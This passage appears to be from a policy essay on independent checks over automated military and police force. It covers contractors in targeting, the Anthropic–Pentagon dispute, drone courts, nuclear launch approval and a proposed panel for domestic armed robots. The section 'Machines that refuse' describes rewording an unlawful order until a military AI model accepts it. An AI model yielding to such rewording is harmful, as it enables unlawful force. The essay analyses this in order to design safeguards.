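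The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who wield it for him. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Chief Justice Roberts gave the ordinary federal courts as an example of offices without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court left open how far Congress can protect officials appointed by a department head or a court.

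Approving military force looks more like executive power than regulating trade does, so an American law protecting approvers from dismissal would probably be unconstitutional unless the approvers were federal judges. Giving judges that task would raise other constitutional objections.

### Dissent against elected control

Protection from dismissal lets an approver refuse without risking their job. Without it, dismissing one approver for refusing shows the others that they could lose their jobs too. Justice Elena Kagan warned in September 2025 that a president who can dismiss commissioners at will may "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

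But protecting approvers from removal also weakens elected control. Voters can't remove an approver who blocks a lawful defence of the country, and under for-cause protection the president they elected can't either without proving misconduct. A mistaken refusal during an attack could lead to more deaths than a mistaken regulation.

Protecting an approver from removal reduces the president's control over policy by an amount that depends on what the approver may decide. A trade commissioner writes rules and brings cases, so protecting one takes substantial control over policy away from the president. An approver who can refuse only on stated legal grounds, subject to a quick appeal, has much less room to substitute his own policy. The case for protection is strongest for that narrow job, and it weakens if approvers may also refuse strikes they think unwise.

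Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters pointed out that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without independence as a condition. The Court has removed the condition and left the powers in place, and Gorsuch expects that taking the powers back would require enough votes to override a veto. A legislature that authorises automated force on condition that independent approvers control it could also lose the condition while the authority remains. To prevent this, the original law could state that the authority to use the force lapses if a court strikes down the approvers' protection from removal.

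### Rules that still work after a dismissal

These cases suggest rules that protect the veto even when they can't protect the approver.

A vacancy should count as a refusal, so that a ruler gains nothing by dismissing the people who refuse. The seat of anyone on forced leave, like Biernat, should also count as a refusal, and so should a seat held by an acting appointee who did not come through the normal appointment process.

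A refusal should bind both a replacement approver and any later panel, unless the facts change or an independent court finds the refusal legally wrong. Dismissing an approver then gains a ruler nothing on the current request, though it may still frighten the other approvers or get him a friendlier answer to the next request. The rule must also cover other offices, such as another command's lawyer or a special panel. A legal opinion from a superior might properly guide approvers, but it should not count as their consent.

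Removals should be public and come with written reasons. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, announced in October 2025 that he would leave after less than a year in a post that usually lasts about three. Reports said he had raised concerns about the strikes. Without a published explanation, Congress and other officers can't tell whether he chose to leave.

Removals should also take effect only after a court has had time to act. In 2012 Hungary cut its judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which freed 274 posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change, but the judges had already gone. When Poland tried something similar in 2017, the court suspended the law before giving its final ruling, which saved the posts of at least some judges, including the president of the Supreme Court. A suspected spy could still be suspended immediately, as long as the suspended seat counts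 as a refusal.

A required delay before removal protects an approver only if someone enforces it. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

In the United States, the rules on vacancies and refused requests may outlast protection from dismissal, because they determine only what counts as approval and still let the president dismiss anyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. A president could argue that, as commander in chief, he needs nobody's consent to use force, and *Slaughter* did not settle that question.

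## What changes when private contractors hold posts in the loop?

When a contractor's analyst leaves the loop, the company assigns someone else to the desk, so the change can happen without the public trace that dismissing a senior military lawyer usually leaves.

### Decisions a contractor may not make

A 1998 U.S. statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Inherently Governmental Functions* (2009), Congress and the executive branch have argued since the 1920s over which functions belong in this category, which are so closely related to it that the government should keep them, and which it should leave to companies.

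The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) forbids contracts for inherently governmental functions and gives twenty examples, including commanding military forces, directing intelligence operations and conducting criminal investigations. None mentions choosing a target or firing a weapon, although the list is not exhaustive.

Instruction 1100.22, a staffing policy that the Department of Defense (2017) amended in December of that year, reserves discretionary decisions about deadly force for government personnel but lets contractors give technical advice on operating weapons. Before the department signs a contract, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement's *207.503 Policy* requires officials to use this instruction to confirm in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

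The acquisition rule's second list covers work that companies can generally do but that "may approach" work reserved for the government. It includes preparing analyses and strategy options for officials and giving them legal advice. Under this list alone, a company might supply the analyst in a targeting cell and even the legal adviser, though the department can set stricter limits.

Analysis falls near the line because it can settle a decision before it reaches the official. A commander choosing from a target list can't ask about evidence that an analyst left out. The rule therefore requires officials to consider how far a contract would restrict the discretion of whoever uses the work. But they must do this when they write the contract, before anyone knows how much commanders will rely on the work. How much a video-screening contract restricts an officer's discretion could depend on whether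 he has time to watch the video himself.

Selecting federal employees is on the list of inherently governmental functions, but a contractor chooses its own staff. When the government contracts out a post, it gives the contractor the power to choose who fills it and keeps only its control over security clearances.

The wording of these rules may change. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that regulators issued interim replacements for every part of the acquisition rules in fiscal year 2025 and have since begun formal rulemaking.

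### Jobs that companies already do

In 2015 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, searched Pentagon contracts for companies that analysed drone footage. It found about ten firms and hundreds of contractors, who made up roughly one in ten of the people processing the military's aerial surveillance. That share is modest, but a contractor watching the feed for a strike may matter more to that strike than analysts who are watching something else.

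Companies have also flown surveillance drones for the Air Force, which reserved the decision to fire for military crews. In policing, SoundThinking sells a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter. The company's employees listen to the sounds that the software flags and decide within about a minute whether to alert the police. An employee who dismisses a sound can prevent armed officers from going to the scene.

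| Post | What a contractor can do without formal approval power |
|---|---|
| Imagery screener | Report a child, or call the child an adult |
| Intelligence analyst | Add a name to a target list or leave it off |
| System operator | Keep the camera on a doubtful detail or move it away |
| Software maintainer | Change how certain the system must be before it shows a target |
| Police or immigration analyst | Mark an address as confirmed or doubtful |

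Immigration enforcement has moved further towards buying leads. In October 2025, Wired reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock at two centres, in Vermont and California. Officers would use the results to find people to arrest, and the most urgent cases would have a 30-minute deadline. The same month, The Intercept reported an ICE plan to pay private firms to locate immigrants, with possible bonuses for results. These were planning documents, so they don't show how the contractors later behaved. But if a firm's bonus depends on results, an analyst who marks an address as doubtful could cost the firm money.

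Public reporting on AI-supported targeting names the companies more often than it describes the people they post to military units. Little has been made public about how many Palantir engineers work beside the targeting staff who use Maven, or what those engineers are allowed to change during an operation.

The software maintainer may be the most important of these contractors. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that when software produces a finished target profile, the person who authorises the strike lacks the context to judge whether it is lawful. On this view, whoever shapes the profile influences the decision more than the approver does. Villar accepts that software which only displays information leaves room for judgement. The argument is legal and doesn't measure how operators behave. Human analysts can also give a commander a misleading summary.

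### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed up to 23 civilians. A special forces team on the ground had feared an attack. A Predator drone, flown by an Air Force crew in Nevada, had followed the vehicles for hours, while screeners in Florida watched the video and sent the crew typed messages describing what they saw.

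The screeners reported at least one possible child. Members of the drone crew openly doubted the report and complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles. The description later became "adolescent", and the crew discussed how dangerous an armed teenager could be. By the time the information reached the ground commander, it gave him little reason to hold back.

In his inquiry, Major General Timothy McHale criticised the drone crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later reported that the lead screener was a contractor employed by SAIC, a large defence company.

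This case is poor evidence that contractors are less careful than soldiers, because the contract screeners raised the possibility that children were present, while uniformed airmen resisted it. But the screeners could only report what they saw, and had no power to stop the strike or to make the crew relay their reports unchanged.

A screener's willingness to speak up affects how often a commander vetoes unlawful strikes. Suppose a commander refuses an unlawful strike 60% of the time if the screener reports children and 10% of the time otherwise. If the screener reports children 80% of the time when they are present, the commander blocks 50% of those strikes. If fear of losing the contract cuts the reporting rate to 40%, he blocks only 30%, although nobody has replaced or pressured him. If five such commanders all had to approve each strike and relied on the same screener, the share blocked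 would fall from 87% to 64%.

### A contractor who says no

Contractors are in one way freer than officers to refuse. Officers commit a crime if they disobey a lawful order, and they can't resign in the middle of an operation. Contractors can usually walk out, though they would lose their jobs. In 2006, Congress extended military law to civilians who accompany forces in the field during certain operations, but the extension probably doesn't cover a screener at a desk in Florida.

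A contractor's refusal is a weak veto, because the company can send a replacement who doesn't share the objection. Contractors also lack some of an officer's reasons to refuse. Officers swear an oath to the Constitution and must disobey clearly unlawful orders, whereas a contractor's job requires no such oath, and ordinary criminal law may be the only legal reason to stop.

| | Uniformed approver | Contractor |
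|---|---|---|
| Oath | To the Constitution | The job requires none |
| Refusing a lawful order | A crime under military law | Usually a matter for the employer |
| Removal from the post | By a superior, though the officer normally keeps rank and pay | By the employer, often without giving a reason |
| Pressure over time | Promotion and assignments | Renewal of the contract as well as promotion |
| Reporting wrongdoing | Military whistleblower law | Contractor whistleblower law, with separate rules for intelligence work |
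| Lawsuits by victims | Mostly barred against the individual | Possible against the company, but much harder for foreigners since 2026 |

A contractor who annoys a commander may endanger colleagues' jobs as well as their own, since the whole team depends on the contract being renewed, whereas an officer may lose a promotion. The government can also end most contracts early for its own convenience, without proving that the company did anything wrong.

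The main whistleblower statute for defence contractors protects employees who tell specified people, such as an inspector general or a member of Congress, about illegality, gross mismanagement or serious danger. Congress wrote it to protect disclosures rather than refusals. An investigation takes months, so the law might compensate a screener who lost a job after reporting a bad strike, but it couldn't delay the strike.

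### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Civil liability could give companies a financial reason to let their staff refuse. The longest-running test was a lawsuit against CACI, which supplied interrogators to the American military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three Iraqi former detainees sued in 2008. Just Security reports that a jury found the company liable in 2024 for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

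CACI argued, among other things, that it shouldn't answer for the interrogators because the Army had controlled them. That defence matters for any contracted post because the more completely a contractor's staff obey the military, the stronger the company's case that it isn't responsible for them. An earlier trial that year had ended with a deadlocked jury.

A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, but in June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the Iraqi plaintiffs relied on. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the Court left room only for claims like those familiar in the eighteenth century: violations of safe conduct, offences against ambassadors, and piracy. The plaintiffs replied that CACI had acted like pirates,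 pursuing profit through cruelty, without a government's permission and beyond any foreign state's jurisdiction.

In March, the Fourth Circuit called the defendants "modern-day pirates". In August, after reconsidering its ruling in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Tech., Inc* (2026), it rejected the comparison and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, said that a US jury had believed them and that this was "the most important part of the case", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represented them.

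The judges threw out the verdict because the men had no right to sue, not because the jury had misjudged what happened. Foreign survivors of an automated strike would face the same obstacle if they sued a contractor under this statute. They could try ordinary injury law, but military contractors have strong defences there too. Congress could create a right to sue, but until it does, foreign victims pose less of a risk to a company than a dissatisfied customer does.

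### Google leaves Project Maven

A whole company can also refuse. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, the programme that today's Maven software grew from, and helped the Pentagon detect objects in drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

Google's managers said that the software flagged images for people to review and wasn't for offensive use. Robert Work, who had set up Maven when he was deputy defence secretary, argued that it could save American and civilian lives. But in June 2018 Google told staff that it would let its Maven contract expire in 2019, and it published a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

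The employees had a veto because Google needed their labour, much as the military needs drone pilots. But their veto covered only Google's part in Maven. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, and Palantir took over a central role. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under rules that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

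Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

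Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" in a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said the department had many other vendors, none of whom would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. There is a democratic argument for his position, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a company's executives.

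The evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations is mixed. Its usage rules were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On those facts it wasn't an approver, since its refusal couldn't stop a particular strike. But Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions for which the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time", which would have put the company in the approval loop for those uses. Michael said this in a declaration made after the designation, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operations beyond its usage rules.

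Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways under different statutes. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but could not ban Anthropic across the government and the defence industry as a penalty for its views. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

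On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

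The majority's fear is more plausible for a future model than for one already installed. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it trains each new one. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a federal health agency, and the company worked with the agency to fix that. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, although tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

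On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep removing Claude from its systems.

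### How easily the state can switch supplier

If several companies can do the same work, the government needs only one of them to agree, as under alternative approval. Suppose five suppliers would each independently refuse an unlawful use 60% of the time. All five would refuse only 8% of the time. If punishing one company lowered each supplier's chance of refusing to 40%, the chance of all five refusing would fall to 1%. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

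OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but replacing the software takes longer. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to be cleared to support top-secret work. The installed models kept working in the meantime. A supplier's refusal therefore affects the military mostly when it needs a new model or an important repair, and by then it may have found another supplier.

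A company with no close rival would have a much stronger veto. After the ban, officials kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. This suggests that suppliers aren't fully interchangeable. The government could still try to compel such a company to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do.

A supplier is partly independent of the president, since he doesn't appoint its executives and it can publish its reasons. But it depends on him for contracts and permits, and its board may care about sales, reputation or the politics of its staff. Nobody can appeal to a court merely because a company has refused a lawful use or agreed to one it should have refused. Requiring a supplier's consent for each strike would move a public power to people whom neither voters nor legislators chose.

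Anthropic's two restrictions worked differently, because they covered whole categories of use and the Pentagon knew them in advance. A legislature could write similar limits into law, which would bind every supplier, so the government could not avoid them by switching companies. Amodei said his proposals came from understanding how Claude fails, and approvers need that information whether or not the company has a veto. A law could also require suppliers to send written warnings about known failures directly to the approvers, and bar the military from punishing a supplier for an honest warning.

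## Could an independent approval body work at the speed of automated force?

A legislature can ban some uses of automated force in advance, but someone still has to decide about the uses it allows. Giving people outside the chain of command a part in that decision raises serious objections. Software can find a target and be ready to fire within seconds, which may leave no time to ask anyone. Armies fight badly when several people share command. Every extra approver could leak a plan. And if one refusal can stop an operation, an enemy could leave the country undefended by bribing a single approver.

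*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (Whitlark, 2019) makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe that the weapons will be launched when the president orders it. If they think debate could hold up an order, they may try to exploit the delay.

Even a short delay is controversial for drones. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The group worries that operators with less time will approve whatever the machine suggests. Its proposal exempts time-critical defences and lets operational commanders waive the rule, so the officer who wants the strike could remove the delay.

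Five seconds might let one operator notice a mistake, but it is far too short for several people to weigh evidence independently. If each of five approvers had a 90% chance of answering in time, all five would answer only 59% of the time, so 41% of lawful strikes would lapse without anyone objecting.

### System, mission and strike

Speed rules out an independent approval body only if people have to approve each strike. They could instead approve a system and its permitted uses, or a mission in a particular area with its own rules.

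| What people approve | Time available | Who could approve it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system and its permitted uses | Months | A full independent body | Where, when and against whom anyone uses it |
| A mission or area, with its rules | Hours or days, if planned | A small panel on call | Mistakes about individual targets |
| A single strike | Often seconds | One operator or commander | Anything that takes time to check |

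Approving systems and missions also leaves command intact, because a panel can refuse a mission but can't choose a different one or redirect a drone. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, compares the case for a single decision-maker to Plato's argument that a ship needs one captain, and points out that Plato used that argument to defend dictatorship. The risk of leaks is real but manageable for a small panel, since the eleven judges of the US surveillance court already handle highly classified requests.

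Several writers on military AI now want to move human control earlier, though not because they fear packing. In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and choosing when and where to use it. Deveraux proposes a checklist for staff to complete before launch. It would set the weapon's flight paths, the area where it may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. It could also narrow the permitted targets for each phase of an operation.

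An independent panel could read such a checklist in an hour. But Deveraux would leave the decision to commanders, at division level or above for the most controversial weapons and perhaps as low as battalion level for others. These commanders all belong to one chain of command, so the proposal would move approval earlier without making it more independent.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, also spreads human control over several stages: design and testing, operation, and supervision. Less control at one stage would require more at another. DiNapoli points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only nominates targets. At a 2020 demonstration, the Army tested one program that generated target coordinates and another that matched targets with weapons. The directive didn't govern either program because neither was a weapon.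 A body that approved systems would need authority over this software too.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose adding a veto even earlier, when universities and companies transfer AI research to military users. They want the communities most exposed to the weapons to hold part of that veto, but concede that hostile actors might gain control of it.

### What approvers lose by deciding earlier

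DiNapoli imagines a commander who orders a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat within a small area. If many men there wear blue hats, a panel reading the mission order could see that the description is too broad. But only someone watching the strike could stop a drone that mistakes a yellow hat for a blue one. The Red Cross, which DiNapoli cites, doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets.

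Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, that if human approval waits until the strike, the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human few real choices. They would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities. That helps if the intent is lawful, but the machines will also carry out unlawful intent, and the last person who could have stopped them is whoever approved the settings.

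An independent body would offer the weakest protection against a ruler if it approved only the system. Officials who approved a robot for riot control under one president would have no say if the next president sent it against an opposition march. The body therefore needs the power to withdraw its approval of a system, and to veto missions in the places where a ruler would most like to misuse the system.

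An independent body would have time to approve individual uses of force mostly in domestic cases. A navy can't convene a panel when a missile is seconds from a ship, so for defence against foreign attack the body can do little more than approve systems and their limits beforehand. This restriction also reduces the damage an enemy agent on the body could do, since delaying approval of a new weapon is less dangerous than refusing permission to fire during an attack.

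Domestic police can usually surround a building or send in officers while they wait for a decision. In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a robot after an hours-long standoff, which would have left time to phone several approvers. A gunman who is still shooting people leaves much less time, so even a domestic rule needs an emergency procedure.

### A court for targeted killing

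In early 2013, after John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA drew attention to drone strikes on suspected terrorists, Americans debated whether judges should approve individual targets. Senator Dianne Feinstein and former Defense Secretary Robert Gates spoke favourably of a special court, according to Nextgov's *Why a Secret Court Won't Solve the Drone-Strike Problem* (2013). The law professor Ilya Somin told a Senate subcommittee that an independent court overseeing strikes in advance deserved "serious consideration", particularly because of the danger to American citizens.

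Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's former chief lawyer, gave arguments for and against a drone court in a 2013 speech (*Jeh Johnson Speech on "A 'Drone Court'"*). Judges with life tenure would make the process more independent and credible, and set an example for other countries that acquire armed drones. But the court would hear only the government's side, in secret, and would probably approve almost everything. Johnson expected critics to call it a rubber stamp, as they did the surveillance court.

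Johnson then went through the Obama administration's test for killing an American citizen abroad. The target had to be a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans and had to pose an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the law of war. Johnson thought a court could plausibly rule only on the target's role. He had seen the feasibility of capturing someone change several times in one night. If officers had to return to a judge after each change, they might reassess the situation less often.

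He also warned that if officers needed a judge's approval only for people they had identified, they would have a reason not to find out who was in a training camp or driving a truck full of explosives.

Some critics thought reviewing drone strikes would damage the courts. American judges decide disputes and do not advise the government. The Japan Times' *Federal court the wrong venue for a drone review* (2013) traces this tradition to 1793, when Chief Justice John Jay declined to answer President George Washington's legal questions about a captured ship. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, wrote that courts were "not institutionally equipped" to decide whom to strike and when. emptywheel's *Shorter Neal Katyal* (2013), a hostile blog post, called his argument dishonest.

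Johnson's distinction between the target's role and the timing of the strike answers part of Katyal's objection. Adding a name to a target list can often wait for a judge, even if the decision to fire can't. The commander would still have to judge the danger to bystanders, which may matter most to the people near the target.

Johnson preferred a stronger process inside the executive branch. He argued that the president's legal advisers are chosen "just like a federal judge", because the president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. But the president can dismiss these advisers, unlike federal judges.

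American courts have also declined to review strikes afterwards. A federal appeals court denied relief in a case about an alleged drone misfire because it considered the matter a political question, according to Courthouse News. Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2017) wrote the court's opinion and a separate one of her own, in which she asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?"

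The constitutional objection is weaker for force used domestically. Johnson accepts the surveillance court because its work grew out of search warrants, whereas judges have no tradition of authorising attacks on enemy fighters. A request to send armed robots into a city is more like a warrant application, although a warrant doesn't ordinarily authorise killing.

### Who would join the president in a nuclear launch

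Proposals to involve more officials in nuclear launch orders mostly avoid the problem of speed by covering only first use, when no enemy nuclear attack is under way. At present the defence secretary has no formal role beyond giving advice if asked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes requiring the defence secretary to certify that a launch order came from the president and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Wellerstein describes several alternatives involving officials who differ greatly in how much they depend on the president.

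| Who must agree | Proposal | Did the president choose them? | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary | Betts and Waxman | Yes, with Senate approval | Yes |
| Attorney general | Betts and Waxman | Yes, with Senate approval | Yes |
| Vice president | Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Usually, as a running mate | No |
| Speaker of the House | Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | No | No |
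| Majority of a committee of congressional leaders | Stone, 1975 | No | No |
| Congress, by declaring war | Markey and Lieu | No | No |

Both officials in Betts and Waxman's proposal owe their jobs to the president. A designee can also sign for either of them, so a president could look for a more cooperative deputy. In October 1973, two senior Justice Department officials refused Richard Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him, and a third carried it out the same evening.

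Betts and Waxman mainly wanted to slow a rash order, guard against hackers and give officers firm legal grounds to resist an order without certificates. Even a loyal attorney general could help with all three. But their plan would do little to stop a president who had chosen both officials with such an order in mind.

The Speaker is a more independent approver and could be from the other party. But the plan by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter lets the president decide alone if the other two approvers can't be reached in time. Wellerstein notes that such a fallback removes an enemy's incentive to kill an approver. It also gives a president an incentive to make the Speaker hard to reach.

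The larger groups have other problems. Jeremy Stone's committee would have about a dozen members. Wellerstein warns that merely asking Congress for consent could cause an international crisis, and adds that members of Congress have often been more bellicose than the president.

Wellerstein also describes how one person can hold two posts meant to check each other. China is believed to require orders from the heads of two committees, but the same man leads both. Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, and has another minister give the second approval when the prime minister holds both jobs.

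Opponents of all these plans can point to the existing system's record. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits that system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. Whitlark proposes instead that the defence secretary and the attorney general discuss possible uses with Congress in peacetime. This would give more people a say before a crisis without giving any of them a veto.

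### Machines that refuse

A refusal mechanism built into the weapon would be fast enough to check every strike. But Forethought's proposal to train military AI to follow the law does not settle who chooses what the system counts as law.

Much of the law that governs military force in practice, including the secret opinion that authorised the American boat strikes, comes from the executive's own lawyers rather than from legislatures or courts. A model trained to treat such opinions as binding would accept whatever they allow, so the attorney general would in effect control the model too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president demands that government AI systems put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let automation proceed.

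A thousand robots running the same model are also much closer to one potential refuser than to a thousand, because if one accepts an order, the rest probably will too. A ruler whose staff had a private copy of the model could reword an order until the copy accepted it. If the model refuses 99.9% of the possible wordings of an unlawful order, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of finding one it accepts.

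Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to break the models and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. An independent approval body could choose the testers and write the legal test cases. The model's refusal could then stop a strike, but its approval should not replace a person's, since a ruler may have found a way to make the model approve.

### A panel for armed robots at home

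Suppose a country lets its police and army use armed robots on its own territory only with the consent of an independent body. Each request must state the place, the purpose, the force permitted and a time limit of up to three days. Trained operators then decide on each use of force within those limits.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | Fifteen members in three groups of five |
| Appointing authorities | Senior judges fill one group, opposition parties another and the government the third |
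| Term | One five-year term, with one seat in each group changing every year |
| Draw | A lottery picks two members from each group when a request arrives |
| Threshold | All six must consent, and a refusal binds later panels unless the facts change |
| Vacancies | Each authority names substitutes in advance, and a seat left empty counts as a refusal |
| Emergency path | Two members on duty, one from the judges' group and one from the opposition's, may approve up to two hours' use against an armed attacker |

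If each member mistakenly refuses 2% of lawful requests, a panel of six blocks 11% of them. One stubborn or bribed member who refuses everything could stop 40% of requests, because the lottery would pick that person for 40% of panels. A country could not accept that in its air defences, but it might for police robots, because officers could still respond without them.

The body could instead let a request pass despite one refusal. Mistaken refusals would then stop only 0.6% of lawful requests, and one obstructive member could not block a request alone. But the body would also block far fewer unlawful requests. If the government's members never refuse and the others each refuse 20% of unlawful requests, the chance of blocking an unlawful request would fall from 59% to 18%.

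### Attacking the panel

Suppose a ruler wants to send armed robots against a peaceful protest and has filled the government's five seats on the panel with loyalists. The table shows the chance that the panel still stops him as his moves add up, depending on how often the other members refuse an unlawful request at the start.

| What the ruler does | Members refuse 20% | Members refuse 50% |
|---|---|---|
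| Fills the government's seats with loyalists | 59% chance of a block | 94% |
| Sponsors a friendly "opposition" party that fills two of the opposition's five seats | 51% | 88% |
| Dismisses members who refuse, which frightens the rest into refusing half as often | 28% | 60% |
| Calls the protest an armed attack and uses the emergency path | 15% | 36% |
| Uses robots that the rule doesn't cover | 0% | 0% |

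The friendly party helps him only a little, because the lottery often picks real opponents and the judges' group remains independent. He could also pack that group by first appointing friendly senior judges, but that would take years because only one of its seats changes each year.

The judges or the opposition have already named the substitutes, so dismissals help him only with later requests, by frightening the other members. Members' willingness to refuse matters more than any of the appointment rules. If the members outside the government's group start out refusing half the time, then after his first three moves the panel still has a 60% chance of stopping him. If they refuse only a fifth of the time, the chance falls to 59% after his first move.

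The emergency path is the weakest point inside the rules, because only two people have to consent, and they have little time to check the ruler's story. Two hours may be enough for robots to seize a parliament. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, so a rule that let the government act first and seek approval the next morning would offer no protection. Refusals also have to bind in an emergency. If the ruler could try again a week later with two different members on duty, the chance that both pairs stopped him would be 2%, or 13% with the braver members.

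The ruler might ignore the panel, as Yoon ignored the missing countersignatures on his decree. To prevent this, engineers could build the robots to stay locked until they receive digital signatures from all six members, or from both duty members in an emergency. The lock would have to be outside the ruler's control.

A ruler who wanted to use armed robots against protesters could avoid the approval panel in several ways. He could give the robots to a border command, which needs no panel because it defends against foreign attack, then declare the protesters foreign agents and bring the robots inland. He could buy unarmed robots and fit weapons later, or hire a company that has its own robots. If the law covers only robots that fire, he could also have software choose the targets and officers pull the triggers.

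A broader law would close some of these gaps. It could cover any machine that helps find targets or apply force on the country's territory, whoever owns it and whatever the government calls the people it is used against. Inspectors who don't answer to the ruler could count the machines and visit the factories, and the legislature could refuse to pay for any that lack the lock. A secret fleet would still need engineers, suppliers and money, any of which might reveal it. But the panel can only refuse requests it receives, so inspectors would have to find the fleet before the ruler used it.

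The ruler could also send human soldiers, whom the panel doesn't control, but they might refuse to fire.
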